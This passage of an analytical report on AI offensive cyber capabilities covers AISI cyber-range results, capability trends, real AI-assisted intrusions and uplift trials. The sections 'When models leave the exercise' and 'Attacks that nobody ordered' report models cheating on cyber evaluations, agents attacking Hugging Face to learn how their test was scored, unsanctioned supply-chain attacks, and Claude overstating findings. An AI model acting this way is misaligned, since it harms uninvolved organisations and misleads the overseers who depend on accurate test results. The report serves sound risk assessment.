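Writing an exploit is one stage of an attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests the others on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out many steps in sequence.

AISI's first well-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four separate zones. The model starts inside the network without login details. Over 32 steps, it has to find weaknesses, steal logins and move from machine to machine until it reaches a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment.

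The third range, "Zero Energy", is much harder. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and the model has to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team (2026) used it to test whether a model could find a way through a network whose designers had tried to leave none. The two earlier ranges contained deliberate weaknesses, but AISI planted none in Zero Energy. It spent five months designing and building the range and had the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) help review the security.

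The table lists the attempts in which each model finished a range.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 version | 3 of 10 | None | No published result |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None | No published result |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | No published result |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No published result | No published result | None |
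| GPT-6 Astra | No published result | No published result | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | No published result | No published result | 12 of 12 |

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed nearly as well as Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that it succeeded in two of ten attempts, and AISI later raised the figure to three.

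With so few attempts, two equally capable models could easily score three and six out of ten by chance. The change on Cooling Tower is more telling: the first version of Mythos Preview never finished it, and a later version finished it three times. The early failures had little to do with industrial equipment, because both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 got stuck in the ordinary office systems that come before it. The later successes are only weak evidence that a model could black out a city, because the attacks on Ukraine's grid took months of preparation inside real networks, and a seven-step simulation leaves most of that out.

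Both early ranges were also easy targets. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes them as small, undefended networks in which the attacker already has initial access. The gang in this report's opening ransomware example has the same kind of access once it has broken into the manufacturer's server. The ranges had no defensive software or defenders, and a model was not penalized for actions that would trigger alarms in a real company.

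### Zero Energy

Zero Energy removes some of these objections. Its network encrypts or signs internal traffic, has a separate computer for the most sensitive administrative work, and uses software that looks for malicious activity on each machine. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. Both Astra models solved it in every run that finished; a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. Even on a cautious reading, twelve successes in twelve attempts imply a true success rate of at least about 78% under the same conditions.

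How the models succeeded also surprised AISI. They formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired tools when the existing ones failed. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

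These costs are low enough that an OC1 hobbyist's $1,000 would pay for five median runs. However, AISI tested versions of the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which a hobbyist could not buy.

Several features of the test made the models' task easier than it would be in a well-run company:

- Nobody was monitoring the network. It had no security team and no person or AI system that responded to an intrusion.
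- AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections, including one that guards login details, because they worked poorly in the simulation.
- The machines lacked security updates issued from September 2026 onwards, although the models had no internet access with which to look up newly announced flaws.
- A misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first.

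The last of these is the most serious. AISI had meant the models to begin outside the protected part of the network. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the mistake put them in what AISI calls a position of "assumed compromise", though still without login details. So Zero Energy, like the earlier ranges, mostly tests what a model can do once it is inside. The next version will have two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. AISI said that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The results fit the second condition well in one respect, because the models received only a goal and invented their own methods. But we think the "beginning to end" part of that condition remains unproven here, because the models did not have to do the hardest part of getting in.

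Other differences could make a real attack easier than the test. Real companies have outdated equipment, forgotten accounts and employees who click on malicious links, and Zero Energy had none of these. A human hacker might also have steered the models past their mistakes, and a larger budget might have helped. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) quotes AISI calling its results "a floor, not a ceiling". Most real networks rely on cloud services, which the range did not include, and it is hard to say whether that makes them easier or harder to attack.

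Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* also reports his view that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

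That share depends heavily on detection, and the evidence on detection is limited. In Irregular's tests, evasion was the only skill at which Astra barely improved on its predecessor, and both succeeded about half the time. The Astra models did get through Zero Energy despite its automated protection, so they can cope with some defensive software. A security team that notices an intruder can do more than software can, such as disconnecting machines or resetting every password. A 15-hour run gives the team time to respond if someone is monitoring the network.

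### When models leave the exercise

In a July 2026 summary, AISI reported that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. This makes the scores harder to interpret, because a model that finds a shortcut to the answer has not shown the skill the test was meant to measure, though it may have shown a different and more alarming one.

OpenAI built a test of this after its own agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. The test set very difficult or impossible exploit-writing tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure. With its production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Later in September, AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models did. (A supply-chain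 attack reaches its victims through software or services that they trust, as NotPetya did through M.E.Doc.) The results don't contradict each other, because the two experiments offered different temptations, but Astra clearly does not avoid unsanctioned attacks in every setting.

During a routine AISI cyber evaluation, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI's later investigation concerned a supply-chain attack by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Nobody had asked for the attack, so it is an example of the autonomy risk that Rodriguez and colleagues describe.

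### How fast the abilities are growing

AISI measures the pace of progress with what it calls a cyber time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. To calculate it, AISI runs the model on a set of self-contained hacking exercises and measures each one's length by estimating how long a human expert would take. The exercises include capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden string. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

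The horizon measures how long a task takes a human, and the model may finish much faster. GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to solve one reverse-engineering task that might take an expert about 12 hours, according to Digital Today.

To describe the trend, AISI fits an exponential curve to the best models at each date:

horizon after t months = starting horizon × 2^(t ÷ d)

where d is the doubling time in months. In November 2025 AISI estimated d at 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, for the period since late 2024. The difference is larger than it may sound. Starting from 16 minutes, a year of progress leads to about 45 minutes with the first figure and to about an hour and a half with the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then came out well above both trends. AISI said in May 2026 that it could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the beginning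 of a faster trend.

One reason it could not tell is that the test had become nearly too easy for the models. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth as well after AISI lifted its limit on tokens. A model that solves every task has a long time horizon, but the test cannot measure how long. The human times are also uncertain, since AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

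AISI also limits each task to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare old and new models, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million. Older models gained little from a larger allowance because they soon lost track of the task. AISI reports that since November 2025, recent models have been able to benefit from budgets 10 to 50 times larger. A fixed limit therefore holds back the newest models most, and it probably makes progress look slower than it is for an attacker willing to pay for more tokens.

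Other estimates of the pace are similar. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, tested models with the help of ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, compared with 9.8 months for the whole period since 2019. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks in general, using results from the research organisation METR. These estimates use the same basic method and many of the same models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measurements would be. But leaving any one model out of AISI's own analysis changes its estimate of 4.7 months only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

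AISI has not published a time horizon for either Astra model in the results above, and one cannot be calculated from cyber range results. But the range results do suggest that progress continued after May. In April, the best model completed an attack on a weakly defended network in three of ten attempts, and by November a model was succeeding every time against a far better protected one.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter, are some months behind the frontier. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the strongest it had tested by mid-2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 on the longer ranges. That put it four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025. A later open-weight model, Kimi K3, also trailed the leading American models. Haigh expects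 open models with abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. This forecast depends on the gap staying about the same, and AISI has so far measured the gap only on tests much easier than Zero Energy.

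## What have real attackers done with AI so far?

Spies and criminals have used AI models at every stage of the attack chain, and in 2026 some began letting AI agents run several stages unattended. The known results are stolen data, passwords and money. As far as is publicly known, nobody has used AI to release a worm like NotPetya or shut down a power grid.

The evidence on how attackers have used AI is patchy. An AI developer can read what an attacker asked its model to do, but usually can't see what happened inside the victim's network. Investigators working for the victim find traces of the intruder, but have to guess whether the intruder used a model. Very few cases have good evidence from both the developer and the victim.

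### GTG-1002

In 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) found the first malware it had seen that uses a language model while running, for example to write new scripts or disguise its own code. GTIG considered this use "still nascent". That November, Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a more serious attack, an espionage campaign in which its programming agent, Claude Code, did most of the hacking.

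Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025 and attributed it to a group backed by the Chinese state, which it called GTG-1002. By Anthropic's account, the group targeted about 30 organisations, broke into a few of them, and had the model do 80 to 90% of the work.

The group ran Claude Code on a computer equipped for hacking and connected it to open-source penetration-testing tools, which companies use to test their own defences. According to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), the model scanned dozens of internet-facing services and exploited a flaw in a public web server to pass commands into the victim's internal cloud systems. There it collected login keys and access tokens and used them to move from system to system, changing its approach when it encountered unexpected infrastructure. It then gathered and compressed tens of thousands of internal records.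 The human operators set the strategy and directed the final download, so they seem to have kept the most consequential decisions for themselves.

The account is detailed, but it comes almost entirely from Anthropic. Outside security researchers complained that the company had published no technical indicators, such as network addresses or file signatures, that others could use to look for the intruders or check the story. Some also doubted that the campaign was very new, because it used ordinary tools. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude had overstated its findings and sometimes invented login details, so people had to check its results.

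The 80 to 90% figure is also hard to interpret, because a model that sends thousands of routine requests does most of the work by volume even if a handful of human decisions determine whether the operation succeeds. Still, a well-resourced group seems to have thought the arrangement good enough to use on real targets. The most likely benefit was that a few operators could work on many organisations at once.

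### The attempt on a Mexican water utility

Another campaign came closer to physical equipment. In 2025 and 2026 an unidentified attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations, including the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area. Dragos, which specialises in securing industrial systems, analysed the intrusions with another security company, Gambit Security.

According to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*, an attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to do reconnaissance, attack passwords and move through office networks. The attacker also had AI write and improve hacking tools almost in real time, including a 17,000-line program for collecting logins and moving between machines. At a water utility, Claude identified a platform connected to the operational technology as a potentially critical target, apparently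 without being told to look for one, and searched for a way to reach it from the office systems. The attempt failed, and the security firm Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had compromised any operational systems.

This evidence is somewhat easier to trust than Anthropic's because companies other than the AI developers did the analysis, although security firms have their own interest in alarming cases. Dragos reached the fairly restrained conclusion that the models produced no new techniques against industrial systems but greatly sped up the use of publicly available ones.

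The head of another security company, Red Sift, went further and said such tools lower the barrier to entry "almost to zero", but the case doesn't establish that. Nobody has identified the attacker, so their prior skill is unknown, and the attack failed at the one stage that could have interrupted the water supply. That failure isn't very reassuring about newer models, though, because a later version of Claude Mythos Preview has completed AISI's simulated attack on industrial equipment.

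### A zero-day in criminal hands

The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the first zero-day exploit that the group believes an attacker developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for administering computer systems over the web. Prominent criminals planned together to use it against many victims at once. GTIG alerted the vendor and thinks it may have stopped the operation before it began.

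GTIG inferred AI's role from the exploit script, which was full of explanatory comments, followed a textbook layout and included a made-up severity score for the flaw. GTIG has "high confidence" that a model helped find the flaw and write the exploit, though it doesn't think the model was Google's.

The script's style is good evidence that a model wrote it, but much weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a criminal could have found the flaw himself and asked a model for the code. GTIG's better argument is that conventional scanners tend to miss this type of flaw, while a language model can find it. The software's developer had written in an exception that contradicted the login rules. Scanners look for crashes and unsafe inputs, but a model can read the code and detect that it permits something the developer meant to forbid.

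The exploit required a valid username and password, so it was far less powerful than an "elite" exploit like the one behind WannaCry. Still, criminals with many stolen passwords could have done a lot of damage with it.

State-backed groups were using AI for similar research. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check exploits for them. GTIG thinks this would be impractical without AI. A suspected Chinese actor used AI agents to look for weaknesses at a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Suspected Russian hackers sent Ukrainian organisations malware padded with harmless AI-written code to disguise it. One program checked the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places. These cases show that attackers found AI useful, but not that any particular break-in depended on it.

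### Agents in live attacks

Google's next report, in September, described an attack in which agents had much more freedom. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, a suspected criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems and built an attack framework from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions. The framework stole thousands of login credentials in under six hours, fixing its own errors and switching network addresses without an operator. Its traffic looked legitimate to outsiders because it came from the victim's own addresses.

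Other attackers have used a ready-made tool. In July 2026 a user called Autumn-27 published ARTEX, a free penetration-testing framework that coordinates several AI agents and connects them to whichever outside model the operator chooses. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using it since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals, energy companies and others. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

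The table shows the main cases linked to ARTEX, as listed in iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*.

| Target | Attacker | Number attacked | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers of ConnectWise, a software supplier | Storm-0940, a China-aligned group, according to Microsoft | More than 2,250 Microsoft 365 customer environments | At least 162 compromised |
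| Organisations in 14 countries | Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, according to CrowdStrike | More than 200 organisations | At least 9 compromised |
| South Korean banks | A Chinese-speaking attacker who also used Claude Code | Three named banks | Personal data of about 67,000 people exposed |
| Various organisations | A South Korean gang, seven of whose suspected members police arrested | More than 90 organisations | About 8.2 million records stolen |

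The ConnectWise attackers attempted to sign in to more than 2,250 customers, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*. Early coverage in Infosecurity Magazine overstated this, saying the compromise "enabled access" to that many. Confirmed compromises amount to about 7% of the attempts, and for Vapor Panda the figure is 4 to 5%. Both figures are minimums, because investigators don't find every break-in. Most attempts probably still failed, but a low success rate is acceptable to an attacker who can try thousands of targets with little effort.

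The FBI also said that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise carry out complex operations. That may well be true, but the attackers in the table vary in skill. The two cases with the most targets involved Chinese espionage groups, which presumably already had plenty of expertise.

In October, ARTEX's creator removed the original from GitHub, a site for sharing code, but copies and a commercial version remain available. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, some of which may belong to legitimate testers rather than criminals.

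### Turning patches into attacks

On 16 November GTIG reported the first case it had seen of attackers using AI to find and exploit flaws "without a human in the loop". The evidence came from a server that its operator had left open to the internet. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* describes the software on the server, which GTIG calls exploit_agent.

When a vendor releases a patch, anyone can compare the new code with the old version and see what changed. Exploit_agent made this comparison for popular web applications, worked out which flaw the vendor had fixed and wrote an exploit for it. It then launched the exploit against sites that had not yet installed the update, as Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains. In other words, it mass-produced n-day exploits. The manufacturer in our opening ransomware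 example had left its server unpatched for two months, and a system like this would have given it far less time to install the update.

The server also held data stolen from victims, scripts for guessing passwords and installing back doors, and a script for removing other hackers' back doors. Comments in one file were in Russian, and the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. GTIG has not said who was responsible.

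GTIG found the attack system itself, which is better evidence of what AI did than the style of a script. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at GTIG, said in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* that this was the first case her team had identified in which language models automated everything from finding a vulnerability to gaining unauthorised access. But "no human in the loop" applies only to those steps, since a person still built the system and presumably decided what to do with the stolen data. The operator may also have been trying the system out, as a comment on the server called exploit_agent a "pilot".

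The same article describes a larger campaign from August against customers of PaperCut, an Australian maker of print-management software. The attackers used language models to test known flaws and compile lists of targets, then attacked hundreds of organisations.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports a forecast that sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks will emerge within three to six months. For now, GTIG says, attackers who use these frameworks are giving up stealth for speed. The tools mostly exploit simple flaws and leave recognisable traces. The laboratory tests told us little about whether defenders would notice an AI agent, but these traces suggest that at present they often can. Detection doesn't help much, though, if the intruder finishes before anyone responds.

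### What 832 banned accounts show

Companies tend to publicise their most striking cases. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) gives a broader view, covering 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic matched the accounts' activity to techniques in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue.

Most of these users wanted help preparing an attack. Among them, 560 (67.3%) used AI to write malware, and only 54 (6.5%) used it to move around inside a victim's network. In the longer version of the study, by Guru and colleagues, 84% sought help with evading defences. Techniques central to many serious intrusions, such as attacks on the systems that manage logins across a Windows network, were less common in the data.

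Anthropic also gave each account a risk score out of 100:

risk score = threat (up to 35) + model's contribution (up to 35) + impact (up to 30)

"Threat" covers the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, while "impact" covers actual or potential harm. The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Anthropic regards this as consistent with AI making attackers more dangerous.

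The share of riskier accounts rose from 33% to 56%, but the techniques themselves changed much less. Searching for accounts inside a compromised network rose by 8.9% and phishing fell by 8.6%, while the median number of techniques per account stayed at 16. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in riskier accounts. It would explain all of it if Anthropic had become about two and a half times as good at catching those accounts, relative to the others, with no change in who was attacking or how. We don't know whether detection improved that much, but it could have, since Anthropic was actively looking for these users.

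The scores also measure how concerning an account is rather than how successful its attacks were. Guru and colleagues added the three parts instead of multiplying them, so that an account with working malware but no known victim would still stand out. That makes sense for a company deciding whom to investigate, but it means we can't tell from a rising average whether more attacks succeeded.

The least skilled users in the study employed about 16 different techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic attributes this small gap to AI performing technical tasks that unskilled users could not do themselves. Alternatively, skilled attackers may do the difficult parts without Claude, where Anthropic can't see them. The skill ratings are also somewhat uncertain, because Claude assigned them based on users' prompts and use of tools. The number of techniques is a poor guide to danger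 anyway. GTG-1002 used only 30, comparable to dozens of medium-risk accounts, but received the maximum score of 100 because of how it linked them together.

### Which attackers are missing

All of these sources cover some attackers much better than others. Anthropic selected the 832 accounts because it had enough detail about their activity. This selection probably favours people who used Claude heavily and hid their intentions badly, and leaves out those who asked a few innocent-looking questions or whom Anthropic never caught.

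Developers' data also leaves out everyone who used a different model. The FBI examined ARTEX systems under attackers' control and found that Chinese models were the most common, especially DeepSeek's cheaper ones, which showed no obvious guardrails in this use. American developers can't monitor those conversations, and nobody can easily monitor a model that attackers run on their own computers. The best state services are probably the least visible, as RAND's interviewees indicated. So developers' data could exaggerate the share of AI misuse that comes from amateurs, even if every entry is correct.

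Security vendors have different biases. They see attacks on their customers and on systems they monitor, and noisy attacks are easier to find than quiet ones. They also sell protection against the threats they describe. Google, for example, offers detection rules for ARTEX in its security product. This is a reason to give more weight to Google's evidence than to phrases like "paradigm shift", though it doesn't make the findings false.

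Records that come directly from an attacker can still be wrong, because models sometimes report successes that did not happen, as GTG-1002's operators found. Amazon's decoy systems recorded what appeared to be ARTEX agents searching for login details to commercial AI services, but Amazon could not verify the agents' reports of what they had achieved elsewhere.

The biggest omission is a comparison with attacks that didn't involve AI. John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, said in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that AI has benefited threat actors' operations. But in March 2026 Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, did not yet see AI as the direct cause of the previous year's breaches, according to Hindustan Times. Both can be right, because an attacker may use AI every day and still break in with a stolen password, as he would have done before. The November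 evidence makes Mandiant's judgement look out of date for late 2026, but there is still no good estimate of how many successful attacks would have failed without AI.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

AI agents have also broken into real systems without any malicious human involved. METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently to learn how their test was scored. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests, and that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. These incidents are not publicly known to have caused large financial loss or physical damage, but they show that some abilities seen in simulations also work against real organisations that were not part of the test.

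### Faster attacks, and one very large theft

So far, AI has most clearly made real attacks faster and more numerous. The attackers used AI to reach hundreds or thousands of targets, sometimes within hours, but mostly by familiar methods such as logging in with stolen passwords and exploiting unpatched software. None of the cases above caused a loss close to $1 billion.

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026). North Korea has rejected the accusation.

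AI had some part in the theft. Binance's investigation, as described in The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), found that the attackers posed as company executives in a fake recruitment process and persuaded an employee to download a coding exercise that contained malware. From his computer, they used one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two other engineers' devices. One of those devices had permission to deploy software, and nine days later the attackers used it to run the script that emptied the wallets. People planned and directed the campaign over several months.

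Outside experts suggested a larger role for AI. *Cyber Heist* (Yaffe-Bellany and Volz) quotes the economist Eswar Prasad, who says that AI is "turbocharging" hackers' ability to find flaws in cryptocurrency systems. The analytics firm Chainalysis saw signs of automation in how the thieves moved the money. But ordinary scripts can also make thousands of transfers, and neither point shows that the thieves used a frontier model of their own.

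Whether this counts as a catastrophe depends on the definition. Binance froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion, which leaves almost $3.5 billion missing, well above the $1 billion threshold in California's law. But that law covers a cyberattack only if a frontier model acts without meaningful human oversight, and people ran this campaign for months. Most of the loss would also fall outside Halstead and Righetti's measure of economic damage, because theft transfers wealth rather than destroying it. Binance said it had replaced 98% of the affected assets, so customers mainly lost access for a few days. The more serious harm could come later, because the proceeds of such thefts are believed to help pay for North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes.

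So far, no publicly known attack has caused a catastrophe because of AI. The Binance case comes closest in size, but the evidence that AI was decisive is weak. The same North Korean group stole $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025 after tricking its chief executive into approving what looked like a routine transaction.

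## Does AI help novices more than experts?

Researchers measure uplift by giving people of different skill levels the same hacking tasks with and without a model and comparing the results. Real attacks like the Binance theft are a poor measure because nobody can rerun them without the AI. The few trials so far suggest that AI mainly helps novices do things they could not do before and helps skilled people work faster. Most of those trials used models from 2025 or earlier.

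### How to measure uplift

In a randomised controlled trial, chance decides which participants get the model. The simplest measure of uplift is then

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

Researchers calculate the difference in success rate with and without the model separately for novices and experts. They can also report the ratio of the two rates, which may rank the groups in the opposite order. If a model raises novices' success rate from 1% to 10% and experts' from 50% to 70%, experts gain more percentage points (20 versus 9), but novices have the larger ratio (10 versus 1.4). The ratio is undefined if no novice succeeds without the model.

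Neither measure shows how much harm the model adds, which also depends on how many people attack, how often, and how much each successful attack harms the victim. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Novices | Expert groups |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | 10,000 | 100 |
| Attacks per actor per year | 1 | 10 |
| Success rate without AI | 0.1% | 20% |
| Success rate with AI | 1% | 30% |
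| Damage per successful attack | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Extra successful attacks per year | 90 | 100 |
| Extra damage per year | $900,000 | $100 million |

The novices' success rate rises tenfold and the experts' by only 50%, yet the experts add more than 100 times as much damage. Almost all of the difference comes from the damage per attack. If AI also let the novices break into targets as valuable as the experts' targets, they would add $90 million a year, nearly as much as the experts. The damage novices add therefore depends heavily on whether a model helps them only with easy targets or also with valuable ones.

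### RAND's trial

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports the most relevant trial, which RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. In the trial, 157 people attempted hacking challenges, half of them with AI and half without. The challenges formed three attack chains and involved network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

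On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among "technical" participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but neither result was statistically significant.

The trial was too small to settle the question. If it had two skill groups of equal size, each comparison was between about 39 people with AI and 39 without, which gives a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points. An 18-point gain could then easily be due to chance, and the difference between gains of 18 and 5 points even more easily. The speed figures also cover only people who finished. If AI helped some weaker novices finish slowly, they would lower the average speed-up, and the true speed-up for any given novice would be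 larger than 2.2.

The uplift for novices was strongest on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave beginners some basic skills or the motivation to continue. This effect might increase the number of people who attempt attacks more than it increases their chance of finishing one.

Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those people (about 16) needed three or more follow-ups. Refusals probably slowed the AI group somewhat, but they are unlikely to explain why almost everyone failed the harder chains. An attacker using a model without safeguards would not face these refusals.

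The trial also provides little evidence about the strongest attackers. RAND designed it to study people below the level of expert offensive researchers, and its technical participants had at most some background in cybersecurity. It therefore compares people at OC1 with technical participants at OC1 or perhaps OC2, and includes no one comparable to a ransomware gang or a state team.

### The same challenges with AI agents

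The trial was out of date within months. In April 2026, RAND researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had been given up to eight hours. The researchers used simple prompts with no meaningful cyber knowledge and intervened only when a process got stuck.

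When an agent can complete one of these challenges entirely by itself, the user's skill hardly matters, and the uplift is whatever the user couldn't do before. Novices and technical participants had both failed the harder chains almost every time, so an agent would help them about equally there.

Sperisen and colleagues did not recruit novices for the second test, so the result shows what the agent can do, not how many novices could use it. Some people would struggle to install Claude Code or notice that it had stalled, although a chatbot could help with both. One agent also saved time and money by using progress that a different model had left on the target system. The targets were passive, with no defenders to detect the attack. Sperisen and colleagues nonetheless think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can already exploit many unpatched systems or will be able to very soon.

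Models have improved since then too. If AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months held, the length of the hacking tasks the best models could complete grew about ninefold between August 2025 and November 2026.

### What skilled people gain

Another controlled study, *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026), looked at reverse engineering, which means understanding a program without its source code. Attackers do this to find flaws in commercial software. The study recruited 24 novices with an average of two years' experience and 24 experts with an average of six. Each person analysed one program with a language model and another without, assigned at random. Two graders scored their written explanations from 0 to 8, and the researchers divided each score by the minutes spent.

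Novices' rate of understanding rose by about 98% with the model, to roughly the experts' level, while experts' rate did not change significantly. The size of the novices' gain is uncertain because the paper gives their unaided rate as 0.04 points per minute in one place and 0.06 in another. Their rate with the model was 0.07, so an unaided rate of 0.06 would mean a much smaller gain.

EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025), a summary by the French institute that took part in the study, offers a reason why experts gained so little. The model helped them recognise standard algorithms two to three times faster, but it also reported flaws that did not exist. Participants, including experts, followed a false lead in about 20% of sessions and sometimes took up to twice as long as a result.

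That explanation is probably out of date. Participants used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and could read the code but not run it. Current agents can test whether a suspected flaw is real before reporting it, which should prevent much of the effort wasted on false leads.

Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 human-only teams on the same 36 challenges in a November 2025 hacking competition.

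| Teams compared | Solve rate of AI teams relative to human teams | Speed advantage of AI teams |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 43% faster |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 186% faster |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 312% faster |

Among the best teams, AI added less to the number of challenges solved and much more to speed. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32.

This pattern seems plausible, but the figures are not very reliable. The teams chose whether to use AI, so those that did may already have been better. The top 5% of AI teams would be only six teams. The 3.2 is an average of the ratios for each challenge, so a few challenges that almost no human team solved could inflate it. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, AI teams solved 27% of the challenges and human teams 16%, a ratio of about 1.7. Hack The Box also sells training in using AI for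 security work.

RAND found weak evidence of the opposite pattern, with novices gaining more speed than technical participants, but this may be noise. Even if the difference is real, the two results are compatible, because RAND's technical participants were far from elite and used chatbots, whereas the best competition teams could use agents and catch their mistakes.

Skilled people may gain more in practice because they use AI more. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in Hack The Box's 2026 competition had AI agents, though only 54 teams in the whole event did. These figures don't show that agents caused the high rankings, and Hack The Box doesn't claim that they did. But a trial that gives every participant a model will miss differences in who would have chosen to use one. Experts are also more wary of a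 model's output. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that repeated errors reduced players' trust in AI, especially among those who knew more about hacking.

### Nine attacks, from phishing to espionage

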